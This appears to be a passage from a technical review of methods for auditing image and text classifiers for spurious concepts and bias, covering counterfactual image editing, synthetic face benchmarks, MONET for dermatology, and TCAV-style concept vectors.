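Here x is an input, f(x) is the model's output for it, and E is the average over inputs. The expression do(C = 1), from Judea Pearl's work on causation, means making the concept present in every input and leaving the other concepts unchanged. Without the two "do"s, the formula would compare inputs that already have the concept with inputs that lack it. In the ruler example, the formula gives 0 with "do" and 0.30 without.

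For a single input, the effect is the difference between the model's outputs for two versions of that input. Goyal and colleagues trained a classifier on photographs of celebrities in which 95% of the women and 5% of the men wore glasses. For one photograph of a person with glasses, the classifier gave "woman" a probability of 0.88. When a generative model removed the glasses, the probability fell to 0.40, an effect of 0.48. Such effects can cancel out in an average. If a concept raised half of the scores by 0.3 and lowered the other half by 0.3, its average effect would be zero.

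The average effect also depends on the inputs. If the ruler raised the score by 0.5 on light skin and had no effect on other skin, its average effect would be 0.45 in a clinic where 90% of patients have light skin and 0.25 in one where half do, even with the same classifier. Goyal and colleagues therefore define the effect relative to a particular process that produces the images.

To test how much an observed difference can depart from the effect of an intervention, the researchers drew pictures of a single bar and trained a classifier to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones. The bars were red or green, and because the pictures were drawn for the test, the researchers could recolour a bar without changing anything else. In one version of the data, 60% of the horizontal bars and 40% of the vertical ones were red. The classifier's outputs for red and green bars differed by 0.21, but recolouring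 a bar had an effect of 0.00. In another version, 99% of the horizontal bars and 1% of the vertical ones were red. The observed difference was 1.00 and the effect of recolouring was 0.58, so this classifier used colour, but less than the observed difference suggested.

Because nobody can recolour a real photograph so cleanly, Goyal and colleagues used a variational autoencoder, a generative model that compresses images into a code and reconstructs them from it. Their model takes the concept as a separate input. When they generated both versions of each picture from the same code, they estimated the effect of the strongly biased colour at 0.59, close to the true 0.58. Comparing an original picture with one generated version gave only 0.30. The results were similar for photographs of bathrooms and showers into which they had pasted an object, where the true effect was 0.69 and the two methods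 gave 0.65 and 0.35 respectively. These results support DeGrave and colleagues' decision to compare two generated images with each other.

Goyal and colleagues also suggest two checks for cases where the true effect is unknown. Changing the class, such as turning a 3 into a 7 for a classifier of handwritten digits, should have a large effect, and changing a meaningless dummy label should have none. In their digit experiment, changing the class had an effect of 0.152, out of a possible 0.2, and changing the dummy label had an effect of 0.003. They note that an estimate can pass both checks and still be wrong. For instance, neither check would reveal the ruler, because the editor adds it only when darkening a lesion.

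### Matched sets of synthetic faces

The best-known disagreement between observational and experimental results in this field concerns software that classifies faces as male or female. In 2018, Buolamwini and Gebru tested three commercial systems on the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, a set of photographs of members of six national parliaments. The systems made far more errors on dark-skinned women than on any other group, and this finding became a standard example of algorithmic bias.

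In *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms* (2020), Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues asked whether skin tone caused these errors. They noticed that almost none of the light-skinned women in the parliamentary photographs had short hair. A classifier that associates short hair with men would therefore do worse on the dark-skinned women, even if it ignored skin tone.

To separate the two, Balakrishnan and colleagues needed faces that differed in one respect at a time. They used StyleGAN2, a generator that turns a list of numbers (a point in its latent space) into a realistic face. They generated 5,000 random faces and paid people online to rate each one for skin tone, hair length, perceived gender, age and other attributes. From these ratings they calculated, for each attribute, the direction in the latent space along which it changed most. At first the directions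 overlapped, so shortening the hair also made the faces look more masculine. They reduced this overlap by adjusting each direction so that moving along it left the estimates of the other attributes unchanged.

The researchers then built 1,000 sets of eight matched faces, which they call transects. Each set contains every combination of light or dark skin, shorter or longer hair, and male or female appearance. Annotators rated all 8,000 faces, and the researchers treated these ratings as the truth, rather than the attributes requested from the generator. For example, one face meant to look female counted as male because annotators saw a man. Removing faces that looked fake, ambiguous or too young to be adults left 5,335. Collecting all the ratings, about 520,000, took about ten hours and cost roughly $6,200, at 1.2 cents each.

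Balakrishnan and colleagues audited two classifiers that they had trained on public collections of faces. On the parliamentary photographs, both followed the familiar pattern of doing worst on dark-skinned women. On the transects, changing the skin tone made no consistent difference, but the classifiers made more errors on women with short hair than on women with longer hair, whatever their skin tone. The researchers also fitted a logistic regression, a statistical model that estimates how each attribute changes the odds of an error when the others stay constant. Facial hair, gender, makeup, hair length and age all had significant effects, but the effect of skin tone was negligible.

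Results from the parliamentary photographs would lead an engineer to add images of dark-skinned women to the training data, while the transect results suggest that the data has too few images of long-haired men, short-haired women of every skin tone, and children.

The disparity on the parliamentary photographs is still real. If dark-skinned women in some population more often have short hair, a classifier that responds to hair will still make more errors on them. A regulator who wants to know which groups bear the errors therefore still needs photographs of real people. Balakrishnan and colleagues tested only their own classifiers so that others could repeat the work, which means the experiment also doesn't establish why the commercial systems failed.

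Cross-talk weakens the finding on skin tone. The generator tended to add earrings when it changed a dark-skinned man into a dark-skinned woman. A classifier could use earrings to recognise women, which would lower its errors on dark-skinned women and might hide an effect of dark skin. Balakrishnan and colleagues noticed the earrings only after the annotators had finished, so the regression could not adjust for them. The generator also often gave men beards when it lengthened their hair, and the researchers think this is why errors did not rise for long-haired men. They had ratings for beards and could adjust for them. An experiment that needs such adjustments is again partly observational, because it can correct only for attributes that somebody has recorded.

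An attribute's average effect can depend on the population sampled. The differences in error between the sexes changed with age, and one of the classifiers often took small boys for girls, so an average effect of gender would depend on how many children are in the sample. The method's claimed advantage is that its results describe the algorithm, whatever the population, which would be true if each attribute had the same effect on everyone.

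### From gender to identity

*Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition* (Liang, Perona and Balakrishnan, 2023) applies the method to systems that decide whether two pictures show the same person. Synthetic faces create an unusual problem here because they depict no real person, so there is no fact about who is in the picture.

Liang and colleagues started with 100 random faces and made six versions of each, one for each combination of race (White, Black or East Asian) and gender (male or female). They treated these 600 faces as 600 different people. They then made more pictures of each person with a different pose, lighting, expression or age, which gave 10,200 images in total. They combined the images into 48,000 pairs, with 12,000 meant to show the same person and 36,000 meant to show two people of the same race and gender.

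Nine people judged each pair on a five-step scale from "likely same" to "likely different". The researchers dropped the two highest and two lowest ratings and treated the average of the other five as the ground truth. Including ratings of single images, they collected 555,000 annotations.

The researchers tested three publicly available models, which differ in training data and partly in design. A model can wrongly reject a pair of pictures that shows one person, or wrongly accept a pair that shows two. A stricter threshold reduces wrong acceptances but increases wrong rejections, so the researchers plotted one error rate against the other for every threshold. Overall, all three models had their lowest error rates on White men and women, though the details depended on what differed between the two pictures.

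| What differed between the pictures | Result by group |
|---|---|
| Pose | Clear differences by race in all three models; the model trained on the Glint360k collection did much worse on Black women |
| Lighting | Fairly even across groups, but the model trained on MS1MV3 did worse on Black and East Asian women |
| Expression | All three models did best on White men |
| Age | All three models did worst on Black men; the model trained on VGGFace2 was clearly better on White faces |

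Differences between men and women were less consistent. Pose and expression affected the models more than age and lighting did.

This is consistent with the negligible effect of skin tone in the earlier study, which tested gender classification rather than face recognition and measured the effect of skin tone alone. Liang and colleagues changed the whole racial appearance of a face, so their experiment can't show which part of that appearance causes the errors.

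The comparison between groups assumes that the generator draws faces from every group equally well. If it gave Black faces less variety, two faces meant to show different Black people would look more alike, and any model would confuse them more often. Human raters found the pairs about equally similar in every group, which is some evidence against this. But people tend to be better at telling apart faces from their own group, and Liang and colleagues could not ensure that their annotators came from different parts of the world.

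To find the directions for race and gender in the latent space, they also labelled 100,000 faces with an existing classifier instead of asking people, a shortcut that Balakrishnan and colleagues had generally avoided. If the classifier's gender labels depend partly on hair length, the direction for gender will include hair length too. Annotators later confirmed that the faces looked as intended in gender, skin tone, age and expression, but this check would not reveal changes in features they weren't asked about. The researchers repeated the analysis with the hair removed from the pictures and found similar trends.

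### Removing things from photographs

Synthetic faces require a generator that can draw the kind of image being audited, and a rating of every attribute. *OCCAM* (Russo, Giordano and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that needs neither. It starts from real photographs and removes one thing at a time. A language model that can read images lists what it sees in a photograph, such as "beak" or "feathers". A second model marks the region each term refers to, and a third paints over that region with a plausible background. The program then records how much the classifier's score for its original answer falls. It needs only black-box access to the classifier.

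The program stores the results for all images in a database that links images, concepts and classes. An auditor can then find which concepts, when removed, lower the score for a given class most on average. In terms of Goyal and colleagues' definition, the average drop is the effect for images that contain the concept. An auditor can't tell from this drop how adding the concept to images that lack it would change the score.

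Russo and colleagues compared OCCAM with CE-FAM, a white-box method that also marks a region for each concept, on 15,380 images for each of three classifiers. For ResNet50, one of the three, removing OCCAM's regions lowered the classifier's confidence by 47% on average, and removing CE-FAM's lowered it by 44%. For the most influential region in each image, the average drop was 94% with OCCAM and 84% with CE-FAM. The calculation counts every rise in confidence as zero, so these averages overstate the net effect for both methods.

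A large fall in the score is not always informative. In one report that a language model wrote from the database, the most important concepts for a class of parrot include "parrot", "avian", "tropical bird" and "macaw". Deleting the parrot from a picture of a parrot is bound to lower the score, so an auditor learns little from it. The report's more useful finding is that removing only the beak or the eye made little difference.

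Painting over a region also works better for objects than for properties. For one classifier, OCCAM listed "youth" among the influential concepts for the class "volleyball". Painting over a region can't remove a person's youth while leaving the person in the picture, so the edit probably removed the player, or at least the face. The method would be unsuitable for auditing the effect of skin tone or head angle.

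Removing one concept at a time can also miss concepts that matter. If either a ball or a net is enough for the classifier to recognise volleyball, removing just one of them will hardly change the score, and both will look unimportant. Russo and colleagues removed several concepts together in a test of five models that match images with text. One model's accuracy fell from 69% to 23% when they removed one influential concept, and to 7% when they removed three. But they chose these concepts by their separate effects, so they might have missed a pair like the ball and the net.

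The painted region might itself disturb the classifier. Russo and colleagues reply that the edited images are statistically very close to the originals, with a Fréchet inception distance (a standard measure of how much two sets of images differ) of 0.76 on one collection and 1.20 on the other. This is weaker evidence than they suggest, because most of each picture is untouched and the measure compares whole collections, so a classifier could still respond to a smear in one corner. Painting over a same-sized region that contains nothing of interest would be a more direct test.

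Four language models and 30 people also rated the written reports. Reports based on the database averaged 4.78 out of 5, against 4.31 for those based on plain text summaries. The ratings covered only five classes and measured how well each report fitted a set of images, so a highly rated report can still be wrong about what the classifier uses.

### What may change along with the concept

For some concepts, it is unclear what should stay the same when the concept is changed, and better image editing would not resolve this. For example, people get grey hair as they get older, so an auditor who makes a face look older has to decide whether its hair should turn grey too.

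In *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations*, Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues (2025) have the auditor answer such questions in advance by drawing a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from one concept to another wherever changing the first would change the second. Their graph has arrows from youth to grey hair and to glasses. When they change a concept, those further along the arrows may also change, with probabilities that the researchers estimate partly from data and partly from assumptions.

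Instead of an average change in score, they calculate the probability of sufficiency:

PS = P(ŷ would be 1 under do(C = 1) | C = 0 and ŷ = 0)

Here ŷ is the class that the model assigns. The formula gives the probability that adding the concept would move an input to class 1, given that the input lacks the concept and the model puts it in class 0. This probability can differ greatly from the causal concept effect. In the ruler example, adding a ruler raises the score from 0.2 to 0.7. The probability of sufficiency is 1 if the classifier raises the alarm at 0.5 and 0 if it raises the alarm at 0.8, but the effect on the score is 0.5 in both cases. A patient may care more about the decision, but an auditor who looks only at decisions will miss a rise in the score that ends just below the threshold.

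Bjøru and colleagues tried this on a classifier that sorts celebrity photographs into young and old. When they added grey hair to people who didn't have it and whom the classifier had labelled young, the label changed to old in 32% of cases (58% for men and 18% for women). Adding glasses changed the label in only 0.2% of cases. The researchers acknowledge that the poorer quality of the images with grey hair may have contributed to the result.

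The probability an auditor reports can depend on the graph, as one photograph of a young woman shows. When the generator made her look older without changing her hair or eyes, the classifier still classified her as young. When it also added grey hair, glasses or both, the classifier classified her as old. An auditor who holds the other concepts fixed will therefore report a probability of 0, while Bjøru and colleagues report 0.121 because they allow for the chance that ageing leads to grey hair or glasses.

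Both figures are valid. The first is a direct effect, which excludes anything that works through the other listed concepts, and the second is a total effect, which includes it. Bjøru and colleagues prefer the total effect because the direct one depends on how many concepts are listed. The direct effect of youth includes everything that comes with age if youth is the only concept on the list, but it is zero if the list also names every wrinkle and grey hair.

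But the total effect also has a weakness, because it mixes facts about the classifier with facts about the world. Bjøru and colleagues' collection contains few people with grey hair, so their causal model assumes that about three-quarters of the population will never go grey. A more realistic assumption would raise the total effect above 0.121, although the classifier would be the same. It seems best to choose the measure that fits the claim being audited. Somebody who suspects age discrimination will want the total effect, since older people suffer from a response to grey hair as much as from a response to wrinkles. An engineer who wants to know what to repair needs the direct effect of each concept.

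Someone also has to draw the graph, and no experiment on the classifier can show whether it is right. Bjøru and colleagues had a language model choose the direction of many of the arrows. They admit that one of these arrows, from gender to smiling, may only reflect social expectations or how people selected the photographs. They also left out any link between age and gender because they considered the correlation between them in the data spurious. To show how much depends on their numerical assumptions, they calculated the result for every model compatible with their graph and the data. For the young woman, the result lay between 0.121 and 0.138. For rare combinations, the range can extend from 0 to 1, and no range covers the possibility that the graph is wrong.

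Some changes make no sense under any graph. Goyal and colleagues' definition assumes that one concept can change while all the others stay the same, and they note that this fails when two concepts exclude each other. A lesion can't have irregular pigment and no pigment, so the effect of removing the pigment while keeping its irregularity is undefined.

Combinations that are merely very unusual are harder to spot, because a generator will produce an image anyway. Bjøru and colleagues used a second classifier, which rates faces as attractive or not, to calculate the effect of giving young women a "5 o'clock shadow". Adding it was enough to change "not attractive" to "attractive" in 14% of cases. They give no figure for removing stubble, presumably because no woman in that group had any. A generator trained on almost no images of women with stubble may well change something else, such as the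 sharpness of the jaw, so the 14% may have nothing to do with stubble. Auditors can avoid this problem by using only inputs for which both values of the concept are plausible, but their findings then don't cover the unusual cases.

### Rewriting a text

Edits to a text are easier to check than edits to a photograph, because a reader can see every word that has changed. Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Explanations of Black-Box NLP Models Using LLM-Generated Counterfactuals*, had language models rewrite restaurant reviews and measured how the rewrites changed the star ratings that other models predicted. For example, testing how service affects the predicted rating of "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter" requires a rewrite that makes the waiter friendly and leaves the food and decor unchanged.

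The instructions come from a causal graph. The rewriting model must preserve confounders, which influence the text and tend to occur with the chosen concept. It may change mediators, which pass on the concept's influence, unless the auditor wants to measure only the direct effect.

This study is valuable because it checks the machine's rewrites against human ones. In an existing collection of reviews, people had edited the same texts in the same way. Gat and colleagues calculated the effect of each change with the human version and with the machine's version, and took the distance between the two results as the error. They did this on five rating models for 24 changes to food, service, ambiance and noise. With ChatGPT as the rewriter, the average error was 0.32 without examples in the prompt and 0.30 with three. A much smaller model that they had trained on pairs of human edits did slightly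 better, at 0.28.

For comparison, they looked for an existing review that differed in the chosen concept but was otherwise similar. This matching gave an error between 0.52 and 0.70, depending on how they searched, compared with 0.66 for a randomly chosen review. Matching can be up to 1,000 times faster than rewriting, but the matched review will also describe a different meal and be written in a different style. Averaging over ten rewrites of each review reduced the errors further, to between 0.24 and 0.29.

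The benchmark can't reveal mistakes that people and language models both make. A person who edits a review to make a rude waiter friendly may also make the rest of the review a little more cheerful, and a language model may do the same. The human and machine edits would then agree, and both would overstate the effect of service.

Gat and colleagues also offer a theoretical argument for the method. An auditor often wants to know only which of two concepts matters more, and they call a method order-faithful if it always ranks concepts by their true effects. They prove that methods based on approximate counterfactuals are order-faithful, and that a method based only on observed data can fail to be when there is a hidden confounder. But the proof assumes that the model's expected output is the same for the approximate counterfactual as under the real intervention, and cross-talk violates that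 assumption. In the ruler example, the auditor reports an effect of 0.05 for pigmentation. If the classifier also had a real response of 0.03 to the lesion's border, the auditor would still rank pigmentation higher, even after measuring the border's effect perfectly.

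## Third approach: measure concepts in real images and inside the model

The third approach uses real, unedited images, so it needs no image generator and avoids the cross-talk that editing tools introduce.

Real images are also needed to measure how often a classifier errs in a particular population, such as the dark-skinned patients at one hospital. The error rate depends on the usual lighting in their photos, their body hair and their mix of diseases, as well as on their skin tone.

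This approach can be observational or internal. In the observational route, people or a second model rate the concepts in each image, and the auditor compares the classifier's errors or scores across these ratings. This needs only black-box access. In the internal route, the auditor looks for the concept in the classifier's activations and calculates how the output responds to changes in it there, which needs white-box access.

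Both routes measure association. The observational route can be confounded, as in the ruler example, and so can the internal route if the images that define a concept also share some other feature.

### Scoring concepts in real images

A simple observational method fits a weighted sum of concepts to the classifier's logits z over many images:

z ≈ w₀ + w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + w_m c_m

Here c₁ is 1 if the image contains the first concept and 0 if it doesn't, and the weight w₁ is that concept's estimated contribution. Like Balakrishnan and colleagues' regression, this method adjusts only for the listed concepts. It also assumes that the concepts don't always occur together and that their contributions are roughly additive.

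The main obstacle is a lack of labels, because most medical image collections record little more than the diagnosis. Dermatologists labelled 48 concepts by hand for the SkinCon collection, but in fewer than 4,000 images, while the ISIC archive of skin images has more than 70,000. *MONET helps paint a clearer picture of medical AI systems* (University of Washington's Allen School, 2024) presents a model that labels images automatically. MONET, short for "medical concept retriever", connects images of skin diseases with medical terms. It is an alternative to the dermatologists' remarks used in the audit by DeGrave, Daneshjou and others, and its GitHub page lists both of them as authors.

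MONET consists of two networks. One turns an image into a vector of 768 numbers, and the other does the same with a sentence. The training data are 105,550 images from medical articles and textbooks, each paired with its accompanying text. Training moves each image's vector closer to the vector of its own text and away from those of other texts, so nobody has to label concepts.

MONET scores "ulcer" in a dermoscopic image by computing the cosine of the angle between the image's vector and the vector of the sentence "This is dermoscopy of ulcer". The cosine is 1 if the two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular. MONET does the same for the sentence without its last word to correct for the wording of the template.

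The team compared MONET's scores with the dermatologists' labels for 21 SkinCon concepts in 1,645 clinical photographs. The average AUC was 0.766, which means that MONET ranks an image without the concept above one with it almost a quarter of the time. CLIP, OpenAI's general image-text model, and a conventional network trained on the labels both reached 0.692. A later summary, reproduced in AlphaNeural's *MONET (Medical cONcept rETriever)*, describes MONET only as competitive with networks trained on labels.

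Random errors of this kind mostly weaken the associations an auditor finds. Systematic errors are worse because, for example, if MONET labelled skin under pink light as inflamed, the auditor would attribute the effect of the lighting to inflammation. The team found that MONET performed evenly across skin tones in clinical photographs, but could not check this for dermoscopic images because no public collection of them covers a wide range of skin tones.

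### Auditing the data, then the classifier

MONET can describe how two sets of images differ. It averages the image vectors in each set, subtracts one average from the other and compares the result with the vector of each concept:

d_c = (m₊ − m₋) · t_c

Here m₊ and m₋ are the two averages, t_c is the vector for the concept's name, and the dot means multiplying the vectors number by number and adding the products. A positive d_c means the concept is more prominent in the first set.

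The team applied this to 10,091 malignant and 61,151 benign images from ISIC. The concepts most typical of the malignant images were ulcers, erosion, warty texture, and pinkish and blue colouring, while orange stickers were most typical of the benign images. Dermatologists had used the stickers to mark lesions, mainly on children, whose lesions are mostly benign. A classifier trained on these images could learn that a sticker means a harmless lesion. An auditor with access to the training data can find this risk before testing any classifier.

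The two biggest sources of images, hospitals in Vienna and Barcelona, differed most in redness. Red images were more often malignant in Barcelona and more often benign in Vienna. The team also note that most of the 1,000 reddest Vienna images are benign, but this adds little evidence, since 82% of all Vienna images are benign.

To audit a classifier, the team group similar-looking test images into clusters and select the clusters where the classifier's accuracy is below its overall average. They match each one with the most similar cluster where the classifier does better, then use MONET to list the concepts more prominent in the cluster with lower accuracy. These concepts are candidate explanations for the errors.

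The team tested the procedure on 100 classifiers with a planted fault. They trained each on 500 malignant images that showed a certain concept, such as crusting, and 500 benign images that didn't. The test images reversed this pattern, and the average AUC fell from 0.779 to 0.458. In 89% of the trials, MONET ranked the planted concept, or another accidentally linked to the diagnosis, among its top three for at least one cluster. CLIP did so in 66%. This criterion is lenient because a match in any of the roughly 20 poorly classified clusters per trial counted, so MONET's lead over CLIP is more informative than the 89%.

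The team then trained a classifier on the images from Vienna. Its AUC was 0.885 on other images from Vienna but 0.707 on those from Barcelona. In one cluster that MONET associated with words such as "erythema" (red skin) and "salmon", the classifier missed 55 of 74 malignant lesions. Conversely, a classifier trained on the Barcelona images flagged as malignant 103 of the 197 benign lesions in a pinkish cluster from Vienna.

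Classifiers that have learned what redness indicates at their own hospital would probably make these errors. But the hospitals may also differ in their cameras, patients and types of tumour, and redness could be a sign of any of these. An auditor could test the explanation by shifting the colour of the images and running the classifiers again, as DeGrave and colleagues did with theirs.

The MONET team also built a concept bottleneck model, a classifier whose only inputs are concept scores. It computes a weighted sum of MONET's scores for 11 concepts that dermatologists chose, so anyone can see from the weights how it uses each score. For example, asymmetry and irregular borders count towards melanoma, and regularity counts against it. The classifier reached an average AUC of 0.892 and beat the alternatives, including a conventional network, in 18 of 20 random splits of the data. However,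 the weights only show how the classifier uses MONET's scores, and those scores may reflect more than the concepts they are named after.

### Building a concept vector

To measure concepts inside the model, the auditor needs only a small set of example images for each concept, not concept labels for the audited images. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* introduced testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), which most of the other methods in this section build on.

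Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a melanoma classifier responds to irregular pigmentation. The auditor collects photographs that show it, along with a set of random photographs. In some of the original experiments, 30 examples of a concept were enough. The auditor runs all the photographs through the classifier and records the activations at a chosen layer. Each photograph is now a point in a space with one dimension per activation. A linear model finds the flat boundary that best separates the concept's points from the random ones. The concept activation vector v has length 1, is perpendicular to this boundary and points towards the concept's side.

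The next step is to calculate how the classifier's output would respond to a tiny step in this direction. Let f(x) be the activations that an image x produces at the chosen layer, and h the rest of the network, which turns these activations into the melanoma logit. The sensitivity of the logit to the concept is the directional derivative

S(x) = lim_{ε→0} [h(f(x) + εv) − h(f(x))] / ε = ∇h(f(x)) · v

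where ∇h is the gradient, with one number for each activation. The TCAV score for a class is the share of its images for which this derivative is positive:

TCAV = (number of images in the class with S(x) > 0) / (number of images in the class)

For a small example, take a layer with two activations, the vector v = (0.6, 0.8) and four images of melanomas:

| Image | Gradient | S(x) |
|---|---|---|
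| A | (2, −1) | 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × (−1) = 0.4 |
| B | (1, 0.5) | 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1.0 |
| C | (0.5, 0.25) | 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.5 |
| D | (−1, 0.5) | 0.6 × (−1) + 0.8 × 0.5 = −0.2 |

Three of the four derivatives are positive, so the score is 0.75. Their size makes no difference. If the first three were 0.1 and the last were −2, the score would still be 0.75, even though a step towards the concept would now lower the logit on average.

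Any set of images, even a meaningless one, produces a vector, so Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with a new batch of random images each time. They keep a concept only if a t-test shows that its scores differ reliably from 0.5, the value they expect if the concept doesn't matter.

In widely used image classifiers, TCAV showed that red mattered for "fire engine" and stripes for "zebra", and that the concept "female" was highly relevant to "apron". Its use on a classifier for diabetic retinopathy, a condition that damages the retina, was closer to an audit. The classifier grades the disease from 0 to 4. For grade 1, TCAV gave a fairly high score to a type of aneurysm that is more typical of grade 2, and the classifier often mistook grade 1 for grade 2. The doctor who reviewed the results said she would like to tell the model to give this sign less weight for grade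 1.

Kim and colleagues also built a test whose correct answer was approximately known. They printed captions on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers and trained four networks on them, each with a different share of wrong captions. They then tested each network on photographs without captions to measure how much it relied on the picture. The TCAV scores agreed well with the results. When 50 people tried to judge from heatmaps whether the picture or the caption mattered more, they were right 52% of the time, about the same as guessing. In a harder test on melanoma classifiers, Rahman and colleagues found that concept vectors identified 11 of 16 known targets.

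The derivative describes what the later layers of the network would do if the activations changed, but the claim that v represents the named concept is based on association. Kim and colleagues built a vector from pictures of chief executives and used it to sort pictures of stripes. The top three were all pinstripes, presumably because executives wear suits. A classifier that responded to suits could therefore get a high score for "CEO".

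### Larger steps and stricter tests

A derivative describes only the immediate surroundings of a point. If the output starts to rise only after the activations have moved some distance, the derivative will be close to zero and the auditor will miss the response. Pfau, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Semantic Interpretability*, therefore take a step of fixed length α along the concept vector and compare the probabilities before and after:

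s(x) = p(f(x) + αv) − p(f(x))

Here p is the probability that the later layers assign to the class. This allows for non-linear effects in those layers, although the concept is still a single direction.

They tested this on images of lymph nodes, using a classifier trained on images with extra contrast wherever there was cancer. They measured how sensitive the classifier was to contrast in each image by changing the contrast by 3% and recording the change in its output. They then took pairs of images and checked whether each method correctly identified the one in which the classifier was more sensitive. Their method was right for 92% of the pairs and TCAV for 45%, but these figures come from an early layer, where TCAV did worst. At the deepest layer they tested, the figures were 91% and 70%. On pictures of clothing with added textures, their method was right for only 64%, apparently because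 the network doesn't represent texture as one consistent direction.

Pfau and colleagues also replaced the t-test. They shuffle the labels marking which images show the concept, build a vector from each shuffled set, and count how often these vectors give a score at least as extreme as the real one. To measure false alarms, they chose concepts and classes that seemed unrelated, such as texture and the great white shark. Before correction for multiple testing, the original TCAV procedure reported an effect in every test of this pair, and their method did so in 13%. The shuffling test accounts for much of the improvement, since using it with TCAV lowered TCAV's rate to 60%.

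But the true answers were unknown, and Pfau and colleagues admit that they chose the pairs by intuition. A shark with zigzags on its skin looks less like a shark, so some of the supposed false alarms may be real effects.

Neither method shows where in an image the network finds the concept. *Visual-TCAV* (De Santis, Campi and colleagues, 2024) maps these places, which lets an auditor notice when a vector for "lesion pigment" responds to hair. It also estimates how much of a class's logit comes from the concept, instead of counting signs. In one example, a network mistook an ox for a Dalmatian, and the concept "spotted" accounted for more than half of the logit for "Dalmatian". Estimates for different concepts can overlap, so an auditor can't add them up to explain a whole decision.

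### Explaining individual mistakes

A TCAV score describes a whole class, but a doctor may want to know why the classifier got one image wrong. *Meaningfully Debugging Model Mistakes using Conceptual Counterfactual Explanations* (Abid, Yuksekgonul and Zou, 2022) searches for the smallest change in concepts that would correct the mistake. It makes the change to the activations, so the image doesn't need to be edited.

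They first build a bank of concept vectors, using 100 images with each concept and 100 without. For a misclassified image, they then look for weights w₁, w₂ and so on that minimise

loss(y, h(f(x) + Σ w_i v_i)) + 0.1 · |w|₁ + 0.01 · |w|₂

The first term is small if the network assigns the correct class y after the change. The other two terms penalise large weights and keep the number of changed concepts low. A large positive weight for "stripes" means adding stripes would help correct the answer, and a negative weight means removing them would. The researchers scale each vector so that a weight of 1 adds the largest amount of the concept observed in real images. They also limit the weights so that the search can't add a concept that is already there or remove one that is absent.

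The researchers tested the method on 20 networks they had trained to recognise five kinds of animal. Each network had one planted association. For one network, every training image of a dog also contained snow, so the network tended to misclassify dogs without snow. On average, the planted concept was among the method's top three explanations for 95% of the mistakes. Testing each concept separately did almost as well, at 91%. When the researchers applied the method to a network without the planted association, the concept was in the top three only 4% of the time, which shows that the method was not just naming whatever the images lacked.

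The test was favourable in one respect, because the bank of about 170 concepts included the correct one. When Abid and colleagues removed that concept, the method returned related ones instead, which could help an auditor find the problem or mislead them.

They also examined a network that distinguishes 114 skin conditions, with an overall accuracy of 20%. For allergic contact dermatitis, its training data had 259 images of the lightest skin tones and 24 of dark skin. The network misclassified 24 test images of this condition on dark skin, and for 23 of them "dark skin type" was among the three concepts with the most negative weights. In a second case, the training data for a network that detects collapsed lungs had no X-rays taken from the side. For all 150 side views that the network misclassified, "lateral view" had the most negative weight.

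Both results fit known gaps in the training data, and clinicians found the explanations plausible. But a control network like the one in the animal test would help here. If a network trained on equal numbers of images of light and dark skin still made many mistakes on dark skin, and the method still named "dark skin type", a shortage of dark-skin training images could not be the explanation.

### Which images and which concepts

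All these methods depend on the probe set, the images that define the concepts. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (2023), Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues investigated how much the choice of probe set matters by using two, ADE20k and Pascal, to explain the same network, which recognises 365 kinds of scene.

A weighted sum of concepts explained "hockey arena" by grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard when the probe set was ADE20k, but by plaything and road when it was Pascal. A method that labels individual neurons gave very different labels to 60 of the 123 neurons compared. One was labeled "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal. Each probe set was also used to build one vector for each of 32 concepts. Most of the vectors identified their concept well, with an average AUC above 0.85, but the two vectors for the same concept were nearly perpendicular, with an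 average cosine of only about 0.08.

This is possible because a layer with hundreds of activations has many directions that separate one set of images from another. The probe sets also differ in content. Dogs appear in 12% of the Pascal images and 0.5% of those in ADE20k, and "dog" appeared in the explanation of "cornfield" produced with Pascal. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend a probe set that resembles the network's training data but acknowledge that few collections have the necessary labels.

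They also found that concepts are often harder to learn than the classes they are used to explain. Explaining "bathroom" by "bathtub" assumes that the network can recognise bathtubs. To test this, they trained simple linear models to detect concepts from the features of a standard network. They measured success by average precision, which is high if images with the concept come at the top of the ranking, and adjusted it for how common each concept is. The median score was 7.6% for the concepts and 37.5% for the scenes. For a collection of bird photographs, it was 2.3% for concepts such as plumage features and 65.9% for the species. "Bathroom" scored 43.3%, higher than all five concepts that one method used to explain it, including toilet (39.9%) and bathtub (11.1%).

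The comparison somewhat favours the scenes, because the network had been trained to recognise them, while only a linear model on top of existing features was trained to recognise the concepts. A network could also respond to the white curve of a bathtub without being able to detect bathtubs reliably, but then "bathtub" would be the wrong name for what it uses.

Ramaswamy and colleagues studied how many concepts people can handle. They recruited 125 people online and had them tick the concepts they saw in an image. The explanation then used the ticked concepts to predict which of four scenes the network had chosen. A comparison group saw ten example images for each scene instead of concepts.

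| Explanation | Median time per image | Share of present concepts recognised | Network's answer predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 17.4 seconds | 71.7% | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 27.5 seconds | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 46.2 seconds | 56.8% | 63.6% |
| Example images only | 11.6 seconds | Not applicable | 60.0% |

Participants took longer when explanations used more concepts, but their predictions did not improve, and even eight concepts were hardly better than example images. Most participants (82%) preferred explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and only 6% chose 64. The researchers therefore suggest an upper limit of 32, though some existing methods use more than 1,000. This limit applies to the concepts an auditor shows people, and an auditor can still test more. Abid and colleagues, for example, search through about 170 concepts but report only the top few.

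Newer methods have dealt with these problems unevenly. OCCAM, the 2026 program that removes objects from photographs, needs no separate probe set because it takes its concepts from the audited images. Image-text models such as MONET can score concepts in the classifier's own training images, as Ramaswamy and colleagues' advice requires. *Synthesized clinical notes enable training robust multimodal AI models* describes Derm1M, a newer model of this kind for dermatology. De Santis and colleagues still need example images for each concept, which they take from a collection of textures, a search engine or an image generator. They calculate each concept's vector as the difference between the average activations for the concept's images and for random images, because earlier work found that this gives more consistent results than training a linear model. This reduces the variation between runs,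 but it can't prevent different probe sets from giving different results.

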